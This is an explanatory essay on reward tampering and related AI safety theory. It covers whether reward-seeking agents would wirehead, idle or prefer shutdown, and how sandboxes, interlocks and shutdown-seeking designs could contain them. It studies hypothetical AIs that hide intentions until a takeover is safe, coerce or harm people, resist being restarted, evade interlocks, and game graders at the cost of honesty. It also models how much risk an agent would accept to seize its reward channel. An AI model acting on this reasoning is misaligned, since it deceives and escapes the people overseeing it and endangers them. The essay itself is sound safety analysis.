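The test can be worth doing even if the agent thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis only a 1% chance, and the effort of holding up the paper reduces its total reward by 0.1. If the camera hypothesis is true, a paper marked 1 gains the agent 0.4 at every later step. The expected gain is therefore 0.004 a step, which makes up for the lost reward in 25 steps. An agent that looked only ten steps ahead wouldn't run the test, and Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness as one possible safeguard.

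The argument rests on six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, and it must be rational about what is worth finding out. It must not have a strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer, and it must be able to run the test without losing much. The last two assumptions are that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything theory doesn't rule out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker ones in a contest. These two matter more for Cohen and colleagues' further claim that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

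The assumption about bias is not always true. If an agent has only ever seen chess boards, the simplest explanation of its reward is that reward comes from winning at chess. The alternative explanation involves a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game and records the winner in a memory cell. Cohen accepts that such an agent might be strongly biased against the alternative. But he expects agents doing useful work in the wider world to know about computers anyway, which makes the alternative much easier for them to consider.

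The agent learns from the paper slip which number determines its reward, but this doesn't give it a reason to care about reward. An agent that already valued a good world would learn from the same experiment that a slip of paper can fool its camera, and would have a reason to keep paper out of the way. The argument therefore applies to agents that keep treating reward as the guide to their goal, whatever they discover about where it comes from. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents.

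### Whether trained agents want reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally don't try to obtain reward. In the training methods Turner mainly had in mind, an algorithm adjusts the agent's network after a reward so that the computations that led to it become more likely in similar situations. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button each time an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's network is probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. When the AI later finds out about the button, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button again and to care less about rubbish. That would be a loss by its present goals, so it doesn't press the button, for much the same reason that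 the factory AI above doesn't rewrite its current reward function.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward needn't produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people want other things. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as rubbish being in the bin when an agent is rewarded for putting it there. Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the behaviour with the highest reward, but their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner does accept that an idealised agent defined as a reward maximiser would wirehead.

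Turner doubts that an AI would be a reward optimiser, meaning one that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Most of what people call reward hacking doesn't show this preference. For example, a model that copies the expected answers into its code to pass a test may only have learned a bad way of completing tasks.

Turner makes this point in a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and also withdraws part of the original case. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

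Cohen thinks some tasks are impossible to do well without pursuing reward. For example, an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, has to use the score to work out what success is. Defenders of Turner's view reply that an agent might chase the score for some further reason, as people do when they enjoy competing. Cohen considers the further reason irrelevant to how the agent behaves. But it matters a good deal to the argument that an AI would stop, because a player who wants to compete gains nothing by editing the scoreboard.

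Another AI safety researcher, Steven Byrnes, replies that the answer depends on the learning algorithm. Turner was mostly thinking of "model-free" methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Byrnes is thinking of agents that imagine possible plans and choose between them using a learned estimate of how good each one is. He thinks the human brain works roughly this way. *Reward button alignment* describes connecting such an agent's reward function to a physical button on a wall. The agent would generally come to want the button pressed, much as an animal that has had a few doses of an addictive drug wants another.

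How the reward arrives also matters. Trainers could pause the agent after it sent an email, score the email out of its sight, and restart it with the reward already in place. The agent would then have no button to become attached to, and sending a good email would itself feel satisfying. Byrnes regards all this as compatible with Turner's argument that an AI will not inevitably want its reward button pressed, since Byrnes claims only that designers could build one that does.

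Byrnes thinks that even the agent with the button would probably not want reward for its own sake. When it first considers wireheading, it judges the plan by its current values. It may understand that it would become hooked and decline for that reason, as many people do with drugs. Byrnes expects brain-like AIs to have a weak drive to wirehead, which they would act on when nothing else was at stake, but probably not a drive to do it at any cost.

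Knowing which training algorithm the designers used may not be enough to predict whether an agent will pursue reward. A forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern, who argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In Gwern's example, an agent chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to choose the left lever and keeps choosing it even if somebody swaps the levers after training. A network with a memory, trained by the same model-free method and given a record of its past rewards, picks the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, with no further training. Tracking reward in this way is weaker than preferring reward to a finished task, but it shows that we can't simply infer that an agent ignores reward because it was trained by a model-free method.

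Recent evidence suggests that language models come to track what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points during reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain programming style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style that graders reward in its documents, the model is following the grader rather than the other authority.

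The tendency to follow the grader grew during training, while the models' responsiveness to other authorities changed much less. This tendency affected honesty as well as style. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed graders rewarded, while the early version's depended on this much less.

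These results are evidence that trained models pay some attention to what earns reward, but they don't establish that reward is a final goal for the models. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, such as by avoiding modification. The experiment doesn't separate these two motives. It also measures how models respond to graders rather than whether they tamper with reward, which other experiments have tested directly.

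### What tampering offers a paperclip-maker

An AI that values the number in its memory or the picture from its camera can easily meet its objective by tampering, at least for the moment. A paperclip-maker that values real paperclips gets no more of them by altering the number or the picture, so it is like Omohundro's robot that wants to win real games. It might still inflate its reward number to stop its operators from retraining it, but it would then go back to making paperclips.

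Preventing tampering therefore weakens the argument that an AI would stop. If designers succeed in making an AI care about the world, as Hibbard proposed, they also remove the easy way to satisfy it, which is tampering with its reward. They may also have given it the wrong goal. The grid-world agent that avoided the user had no incentive to wirehead, and it kept collecting rocks. Such an AI could stop only if its goal could be met in the world.

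## When an AI would idle or prefer to be shut down

The argument that an AI would stop is strongest for one that values its reward, because it can satisfy its goal by tampering with that reward. If the reward has a maximum that the AI can easily reach, and the reward will then stay there, the AI no longer needs its factory, its operators or more computers. It is less clear that it would stop acting. Whether it would prefer to be shut down depends partly on where its designers put zero on the reward scale.

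### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known version of the argument is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, which was circulating by April 2018. According to *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post about it, Bach tweeted that no superintelligent AI would bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". The theorem is named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. In the post's version, the paperclip AI would foresee how hard it is to turn the universe into paperclips and would drug itself to stop caring about them. The post also quotes a 1971 novel by Stanisław Lem in which intelligent machines compare the effort of doing a task with that of getting out of it, and some play stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

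Bach gives no definitions or proof for his claim, so it isn't really a theorem. It assumes that the AI wants reward and predicts how the AI would get it. A longer defence, *The Lebowski theorem: charitable reads of anti AGI x risk*, makes the same argument about an AI that earns reward for the smiling faces its cameras detect. Falsifying the images would be quicker and less risky than covering the solar system with tiny smiling faces. One commenter asks whether this assumes a lazy AI. It need not, because a maximiser that discounts later rewards, or that might fail at the harder task, has a reason to take the quick and safe route even if it has no aversion to effort.

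The claim doesn't cover what the AI does after hacking its reward function. The idea that it would then relax comes from the film.

The usual objection is that a chess AI that wants real wins would not edit its counter. The reply in the longer defence is that an AI that understood chess well enough to reject every way of cheating could equally well understand an instruction not to endanger anyone, so making AI safe would be easy. But an AI can have no interest in tampering and still have the wrong goal, like the grid-world agent that kept collecting rocks. Another commenter imagines an AI that fills the universe with chess boards piled high with microscopic pieces.

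An AI might also find a shortcut that doesn't involve tampering. A third commenter suggests that a paperclip AI might stop after concluding that the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many paperclips. That could happen if its utility were the total number of paperclips in existence, because no action would change an infinite total, but not if it counted only the paperclips it had made.

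The same commenter discusses the idea that we see no aliens because every advanced civilisation wireheads itself, and replies that the few individuals who resisted would spread. Similarly, AI developers have no use for a system that stops working, so they would probably keep changing the design until they had one that didn't stop. Even if Bach were right about most possible AIs, the ones in use could be exceptions.

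### When every plan scores the maximum

If an AI has successfully tampered with its reward and is certain of getting the maximum whatever it does, all its plans tie. What it does next then depends on how its program breaks ties.

A robot that can move in eight directions or stay still, and that breaks ties at random, will stay still one time in nine when all nine options are tied. The chance that it stays still ten times in a row is about 1 in 3.5 billion. The robot would therefore keep moving, but it wouldn't expand, because building a factory takes thousands of steps in the right order and random choices would almost never produce them.

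Other ways of breaking ties lead to different behavior. A program that picks the first option on a list will rest if its designers happened to put "do nothing" first. A trained network may continue its habitual behavior, such as making paperclips or renting more computers. An indifferent agent has no reason either to expand or to stop an expansion already under way.

Designers could make idling the best option by attaching a small penalty to every action. If the maximum reward is 1 per step and the penalty is 0.001, an agent whose reward is secure gets 1 for idling and 0.999 for acting, so it idles. This is probably the strongest case that a maximiser would stop, but it depends heavily on the reward being secure. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's future reward is worth 100, so it would accept the penalty for any action that reduced its risk of losing that reward by more than 1 in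 100,000. This gives it a motive to protect the reward.

### Whether extreme reward would incapacitate a machine

A drug can leave an addict unable to do anything else, but wireheading usually wouldn't stop an AI in this way. The drug acts on the same brain that the addict plans with, and the addict's body still needs food and sleep. In a machine, reward is usually a number that a learning or planning procedure takes as input. A large number doesn't make the procedure work less well, just as a chess program doesn't calculate more slowly when it finds a winning position. Ring and Orseau's agent could use the delusion box to fake its reward and still reason as well as before.

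However, constant reward could impair learning. Many algorithms adjust an agent according to how much its reward differs from what it expected. Once the agent always gets and expects the maximum reward, the difference is zero and the adjustments stop. The agent would keep its existing abilities but might adapt poorly to anything new.

A very large reward could also break the software. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that replaces its reward function with one that returns 10^10000. The standard 64-bit floating-point format can't hold anything above about 1.8 × 10^308, so a program using it would record infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives an invalid value, and if that value reached a neural network's weights, the network would stop producing sensible output. An agent that knew this could choose a smaller reward.

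Holtman describes a more physical accident. The agent wants large numbers in the input registers that hold its paperclip count. But its model of the world treats its actions as free choices, and may not represent that they come from the hardware next to the registers. In that case, the agent is mostly indifferent to that hardware, and might crash after pushing some of it aside to reach the registers.

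An AI could incapacitate itself by tampering clumsily, without becoming absorbed in pleasure. This is not a reliable safeguard, because a more capable AI is less likely to make such mistakes.

### Rewards that make death attractive

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines when an idealised agent would prefer to stop existing. The agent is AIXI, which can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but researchers use it as a model of general intelligence.

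AIXI predicts its next observation by combining the predictions of every possible program of a certain kind. Some of these programs run forever without producing another prediction, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. As a result, its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one observation a probability of 0.6 and the only other possible observation 0.3. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

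They prove that this kind of death has the same value to the agent as entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. This is because the agent's value is a sum of discounted rewards, each multiplied by its probability, so steps that never happen and steps with a reward of 0 both add nothing.

Whether death is good or bad for the agent then depends on the other rewards. Death is the worst possible outcome if they lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. If the rewards are never negative and at least one available action is worth more than 0, an agent that knows how its environment works avoids any action that would certainly kill it. If all the rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

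For example, if an agent earns 0.8 a step for good work and has a discount factor of 0.9, its future is worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes that value to −0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −2.

| What the agent does | Original reward per step | Original value | New reward per step | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 0.8 | 8 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Works badly | 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | −5 |
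| Tampers permanently | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dies | None | 0 | None | 0 |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices. Here, each way of staying alive loses 10 in value, so their order and the gaps between them stay the same. But a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from, so the value of death stays at 0. The agent that worked to stay alive now prefers to die, even though its designers haven't changed which tasks they want done.

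On the new scale, an agent that can get a steady reward of 0 by tampering is indifferent between tampering and death. If its reward then stays at 0 whatever it does, every action has a value of 0. Martin and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs because the agent has no interesting decision to make.

Small changes break the tie. If there is a 1% chance that a technician will immediately undo the tampering and leave the agent on −0.2 a step forever, the agent's future is worth −0.02 and it prefers death. If tampering instead yields 0.001 a step, its future is worth 0.01 and it prefers to live. If the agent must do three steps of ordinary work at −0.2 each before it can tamper, its future is worth about −0.54, so it prefers to die immediately. On the original scale, a tampering agent would lose 10 by dying, more than any other agent in the table.

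*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) identifies a more general difficulty with keeping agents neutral about being switched off. Its theorems suggest that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they lose something by doing so. Designers who hope that a satisfied agent won't care whether it is on or off are therefore hoping for something unusual.

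AIXI itself doesn't know how its environment works, and it can't learn from its own death, the only event that could confirm that the environment is deadly. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the more it favours the hypothesis that it is safe, whatever the true risk. Suppose an agent starts out evenly divided between no risk and a 1% risk of death at each step. After surviving 100 steps, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of about 27%, and after 500 steps less than 1%. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

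The results also depend on reading the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death. They suggest that the gap might instead represent complete ignorance about what comes next, and examine an agent that assumes the worst. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the worst is a reward of 0 forever, and the result is the same as before. If they run from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, which would be worth −10 in the example above, so the agent wouldn't seek out the gap.

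In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) cites an experiment on game-playing agents that learned from curiosity. Death only sent the agents back to the beginning of the game, but they avoided it because they already knew the beginning too well. Whether an agent seeks or avoids being switched off depends on the value its designers' formula assigns in place of the future rewards it loses.

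Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards for safety, so that an agent would want to die. A weak agent might be unable to kill itself, but one that became capable enough would do so instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that designers would have to give it a safe way to die.

### An AI whose only final goal is to be shut down

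Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, developed this idea into a proposal to build AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson would therefore put obstacles in its way. For example, designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and give the AI access once it has done enough work. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off, so the button would act as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

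The goal of shutting down also avoids the endless checking that a goal like painting a car red can cause. While the AI is still thinking, it can be certain that it hasn't yet succeeded, and once it has shut down, it can't keep checking. Goldstein and Robinson compare this certainty to Descartes's argument that a thinker can't doubt its own existence.

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an AI that escapes the inner one can reach a shutdown button. Any ability that would worry the designers should give the AI a quick way out of the inner sandbox. If they fear that the AI could manipulate people, they might include puzzles about what other people are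 thinking, which should be easier than actually manipulating someone. An AI that can't get out gives up and does its secondary task.

The button has to turn the AI off. Conitzer notes that if it only recorded a press, the AI might press it repeatedly or acquire resources to make sure the press had counted. But if the AI cares only about being off, and not about the button, it might choose a destructive way to shut down, such as blowing up the world.

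#### Coercing people into pressing the button

An AI that wants people to shut it down may find it easier to alarm them than to do its work. Suppose its operators promise to switch it off once it has cured a disease. It might get switched off sooner by setting fire to the laboratory. Commenters on *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, an online draft of the proposal, compare this AI with one that threatens to blow up a building unless people pay for a staple factory. People can respond to the staple-maker by turning it off, which it doesn't want, but the same response would give the shutdown-seeking AI what it wants. One commenter doubts that the shutdown-seeking AI would stop at threats, since doing real harm could make people act faster.

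In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm and would only lead to the AI being off. The published version is more cautious and treats manipulation as a problem in designing the AI's surroundings. After an AI misbehaved, its designers could build a new version with different incentives. They could also use a slow shutdown, which cuts the AI's computing power until it is too weak to manipulate anyone but still on. This plan is reasonable if the AI's first attempt at coercion is something like a disturbing picture, but not if it kills people.

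#### Guarding against being restarted

A commenter on the draft points out that an AI that wants to be off permanently might disempower humanity first, so that nobody could turn it back on. An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it is off. An AI that learned in training to shut down as many times as possible might try to control both the off switch and the on switch.

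Goldstein and Robinson reply that an attack on humanity might fail, and people might then stop the AI from reaching its goal, so pressing the button is more reliable. This argument is good for an AI that people could probably defeat, but it gets weaker as the AI becomes stronger. Suppose that pressing the button leaves a 2% chance of revival, while a successful attack removes that chance and a failed one means that people keep the AI running. Attacking is then the better choice only if the attack would fail less than 2% of the time.

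A second reply is that people who notice an attack can always let the AI shut down. That might limit the damage, but it also weakens the first reply, because an AI that gets what it wants after a failed attack loses very little by failing.

#### Copies, helpers and training

An AI that wants to turn itself off needs some idea of what counts as itself. The writer Gwern, commenting on the draft, asks whether that would include other running copies, stored weights or a slightly retrained version. Any of these that the AI leaves out may remain after it shuts down, but including everything similar to itself gives it more to destroy. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it might try to destroy the whole world to be sure.

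The AI might also build helpers that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to be as wary of unsafe helpers as people are, and so to give them the same goal of shutting down. Gwern objects that the AI's goal gives it no reason to care what other AIs do after it has shut down. The objection seems right for helpers that finish their work and cause trouble later, but Goldstein and Robinson's argument covers those that might interfere with the shutdown itself.

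Training could also produce a goal slightly different from the intended one. An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might end up wanting to press the button rather than be off, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent that learns to value steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself may stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

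Conitzer lists the conditions for proving that the nested sandboxes prevent dangerous AI. An AI must become able to escape the inner sandbox at a lower level of ability than the level at which it becomes dangerous. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one, that AI must immediately press the button, and the developers must then stop. Stopping may be the hardest condition to meet, because a company whose product keeps turning itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until it builds an AI that can do harm before it can reach the button.

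### Halting an agent that expects too much reward

Holtman proposes a mechanism that halts an agent whether or not it prefers to stop. At each step, the agent works out its best plan and that plan's expected utility. If the expected utility exceeds a maximum set by the designers, a safety interlock switches the agent into a stopped mode, in which it takes no further action. Holtman treats expected utility as a measure of the agent's power, so the interlock is meant to catch any sudden increase in that power.

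The interlock would also stop many attempts at wireheading. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a step with a discount factor of 0.9, so making paperclips has an expected utility of 100, and the designers set the interlock's maximum at 1,000. The agent then finds that it could install a reward function that gives 10^10000. Even with a 1% chance of success, the plan's expected utility is far above 1,000, so the interlock halts the agent before it can begin, and it never receives the reward.

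An ordinary maximiser would have a reason to disable the interlock, which halts the agent when its expected utility exceeds a maximum. Holtman's agent has no direct reason to do so, because it plans in an imagined world that has no interlock, then carries out the chosen action in the real one. It can still have indirect reasons. For example, it might plan to threaten people into making paperclips and to block their emergency stop button first. The interlock halts the agent if the plan is promising enough to push expected utility above the maximum, but the agent may go ahead with a plan that is only moderately promising.

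Holtman also suggests capping the reward at each step, for example at 5,000 paperclips, which makes tampering less attractive. In the example above, that would limit the agent's total to 50,000. The designers would have to keep the interlock's maximum below this figure, or tampering could never trigger it.

A further safeguard resembles Conitzer's inner sandbox. The designers add a decoy button that gives more reward than any tampering could, and protect it with alarms that carry a smaller penalty than those around the reward machinery. An agent that finds a way past the alarms should press the decoy first, which triggers the interlock, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent preferring to be shut down.

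The interlock may also fail to stop helpers the agent builds. The agent's expected utility includes whatever its helpers would achieve, so the interlock may halt the agent before it finishes building the first one. But if expected utility passes the maximum only after a helper is running, the interlock halts the agent and leaves the helper active. The helper probably won't have its own interlock, since the agent built it to make paperclips and an interlock wouldn't help with that.

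## Why a satisfied AI might keep acquiring resources

An AI whose reward is already at the maximum can still lose it. Its power supply might fail, or its operators might notice that it has tampered with its reward and restore the original program. If the AI cares about future reward as well as today's, it has reason to try to prevent these losses.

An AI that has met its goal may still acquire resources to make its success last (the duration motive), to be surer of it (the certainty motive), or to stop anyone who could end it (the threat motive). Yudkowsky and Soares's AI that only wants a particular car to be red could have all three motives. They expect it to keep checking the colour and to build defences so that nobody can ever paint the car blue. It would also need to repaint the car as the colour faded.

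The strength of these motives depends on how long the AI wants its goal to stay met. An AI that wants a car to be red at noon on Friday has no reason to guard it on Saturday, but one that wants the car to stay red for as long as possible always has a reason to keep guarding it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI wants to defend even one thing until the end of time, it will prefer to spend the universe's resources on defences, in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now.

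### An agent that behaves as if it only wanted to survive

Ring and Orseau's reward-learning agent uses the delusion box to fix its observed reward at 1. In the second half of their paper, they place the agent's program inside the environment, where other things can read and rewrite it, and ask what the agent would do.

Ring and Orseau get their clearest answer from a simple case in which the agent's program is always either the original or a "simpleton" that takes the same action every time and sets the box to show 0. The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 while the original program is in place and 0 while the simpleton is. They compare this agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The two agents score 1 in exactly the same circumstances and look equally far ahead, so they have the same best plan.

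This argument applies to an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works, though Ring and Orseau think a learning agent would probably come to behave the same way. It also depends on the agent still seeing threats while it fakes its reward. The goal-seeking agent blinds itself when it uses the box, so they suggest it might first try to reach a safe state by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

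An agent that wants to survive won't always expand. In a world with no dangers, it has nothing to do. It can also become timid. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is confident of this, it never takes that action again, so it wouldn't find out if the action later became harmless. Wanting to survive can give an agent a motive to gather resources, but whether it does so depends on what threatens it and whether resources would help.

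### Whether more energy always helps

Cohen and colleagues claim that more resources would always help their agent secure its reward. Once the agent has learned that its reward depends on the number its camera sees, it tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce that risk, according to the article in The Conversation. The agent would therefore want to use all the available energy on Earth to fortify its camera, which would leave none for people.

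In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the host objects that an agent able to build a defence against comets could more easily edit its own code. Cohen replies that if the agent only set its reward to the maximum, people would notice and shut it down. To keep the reward, it would also have to prevent anyone from undoing the change. This is a good reply to Bach's Lebowski theorem, which leaves out the effort of keeping the hack in place.

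Cohen says that if the agent could raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10^−6 to 1 − 10^−7, it would do so. That is true if the attempt carries no risk. But the gain is only nine chances in ten million, so the agent would refuse if the attempt added a greater chance of losing everything. Cohen says later in the interview that when things are already going extremely well, the agent has less reason to try something new, such as taking its own computer apart, because something might go wrong.

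The energy argument therefore holds only if the agent can collect energy at almost no risk to itself. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent could. Without that assumption, the agent still prefers more protection but may judge that fighting for it is more dangerous than going without.

### Hiding until tampering is safe

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI can acquire these motives before it has successfully tampered, because the prospect of tampering later is enough. They compare a reward-trained AI to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by handing it fish, but a grown grizzly that understands its own strength can take the fish, so it has no reason to do the tricks.

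An AI that wants reward until the end of time has to keep control of the computer memory that stores its reward value. It therefore needs electricity and replacement parts, and it needs people not to switch it off, so Bengio and colleagues think it might want control over much of human society and its infrastructure.

If people discovered the tampering too early, the AI would lose its chance. It would do better to wait, hiding its intentions and gathering power, until it had a workable plan for taking over. Bengio and colleagues add that the reward available after a takeover could be so much greater that the AI might pursue ordinary reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion.

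This argument applies only to an AI that wants reward over a long future. If training produces such AIs, good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI is safe, because an AI waiting for a chance to acquire more resources would also behave well.

Giving such an AI more computers or energy wouldn't remove its reason to seize control, since people would still control its reward channel. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) notes that this reason for conflict can't be reduced to a desire for more physical resources. Letting AIs build their own industry in space might not avoid this conflict either. The paper argues that control of the reward channel would matter even more there, because long missions need AIs that act with less supervision.

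### How much risk the motive is worth

A simple model shows how far an AI might go to protect its reward. Suppose it receives 1 unit of reward a day, starting today, until its reward channel fails. Let h be the chance of failure each day, and let γ be the agent's discount factor for one day. The agent receives tomorrow's reward with probability 1 − h and multiplies it by γ. It does the same for each later day, so the value of its future is:

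1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − h))

An impatient agent with γ = 0.99 cares mostly about the next few months, while a patient one with γ = 0.999999 cares mostly about the next few thousand years. At first h is 0.001, so the reward channel lasts a little under three years on average. Either agent could cut h to 0.0001 by seizing control of its data centre and power supply, which would extend the average to about 27 years.

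| Agent | Value when h = 0.001 | Value when h = 0.0001 | Largest risk of losing everything it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 91.0 | 99.0 | 8% |
| Patient | 999 | About 9,900 | 90% |

The last column is for an agent that loses all its future reward if its attempt to seize control fails. An attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success times the value after success exceeds the value now. The impatient agent therefore needs a chance of success above about 92% (91.0 ÷ 99.0), while the patient agent needs only about 10%.

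The agents differ so much because discounting has nearly the same effect as an extra risk of failure. The impatient agent loses 1% of its future's value a day to discounting, ten times what it loses to the risk of failure, so fixing its reward channel makes little difference. The patient agent loses only a millionth a day to discounting, so the risk that the channel will fail is almost the only thing limiting the value of its future.

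Both agents become more cautious as they become safer. The next table shows the largest risk of losing everything that each would accept to cut h by another factor of ten.

| Cut in daily failure risk | Impatient agent | Patient agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 to 10^−4 | 8% | 90% |
| 10^−4 to 10^−5 | 0.9% | 89% |
| 10^−5 to 10^−6 | 0.09% | 82% |
| 10^−6 to 10^−7 | 0.009% | 45% |
| 10^−7 to 10^−8 | 0.0009% | 8% |

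Neither column ever reaches zero, so both agents would always accept more protection if it were free and safe. But even the patient agent eventually has too much to lose to take much risk for it. The exception would be an agent that didn't discount the future at all. Its future would be worth 1 ÷ h, so it would accept a 90% risk for every tenfold cut in h, however safe it already was.

The model leaves out a good deal. People might repair the reward channel after a failed attempt and let the agent carry on, in which case the agent would accept larger risks than the model predicts. The agent's chance of failure might also change over time, for instance as its operators came to trust it.

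### Short horizons

An agent with a short enough horizon has little reason to seize control. The impatient agent values a reward that arrives in a year at only 2.6% of the same reward today, while the patient agent discounts it by less than 0.04%. The impatient agent therefore wouldn't spend a year hiding and gathering power, as Bengio and colleagues fear an AI might, if that meant giving up much reward in the meantime. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen agrees that an agent shouldn't try to take over if it cares only about its next five rewards or discounts heavily enough.

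Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, designed an agent that has no use for power over the outside world. It works on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent can't affect the outside world until then, and by that time it has already received all the reward it cares about.

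They prove that the agent eventually learns that the outside world is irrelevant, given an assumption they test empirically. They also prove that it learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. However, nobody could run the agent, because it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The proof also allows that, before the agent learns the outside world is irrelevant, it might still try to influence it.

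Developers have commercial reasons to build AIs that care about the longer term, since an AI that cares only about the next few minutes may be poor at work that takes months. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes how this could go wrong with AIs that want to do well by whatever measure their developers select for, such as reward. If such an AI cares about the distant future, it might expect later AIs to take over and reward those that helped them. It could then contribute to a takeover without planning one. Redwood Research presents this as speculation, and it depends on the AI trusting those later AIs to reward it.

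### The cost of effort

Even a tiny penalty for effort can remove an AI's incentive to keep making sure that its goal is met. Suppose an AI gets one unit of utility if its car is red, and is already 99.9999% sure that it is. Further checking is worth at most a millionth of a unit, so a penalty of a hundred-thousandth of a unit for each action would make it stop checking.

The duration motive can be much stronger. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an agent that can take control by accepting a one-off loss C. It then receives its usual reward forever with no risk of termination. If h is 0.001 and the agent keeps its reward on the day it takes control, the impatient agent in the example above would accept a loss of at most about 9 days' reward, and the patient agent would accept up to about 999,000 days' reward. Designers could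 try to increase C by making the AI value people and their authority. The paper contrasts agents that care only about their task reward with agents whose utility falls drastically if they harm people or seize unauthorised power.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an aversion to effort would restrain a very capable AI. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of their supplement, they imagine a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and leave the work to it. A lazy superintelligence might do the same. More generally, as an AI becomes more capable, taking control requires less effort, while the benefit stays the same. A penalty on effort that deters today's AI may therefore be far too small to deter its successor.

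### The danger of provoking people

An AI that tries to protect its reward may make its operators more likely to shut it down. Suppose the patient agent starts renting extra computers without permission and its operators find out, raising its daily risk of losing the reward channel from 0.001 to 0.1. The value of its future then falls from 999 to about 10. Unless it can hide what it is doing or prevent its operators from stopping it, it would do better not to rent the computers.

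Cohen concludes that people will shut off an AI that does anything that looks bad but falls short of a takeover, so a capable agent won't do such things. This is reassuring about an AI that can't take over, but it also means developers may get no small warnings from one that is becoming able to. That conclusion assumes the AI judges its chances accurately. A less competent one might attempt a takeover too early and reveal the problem.

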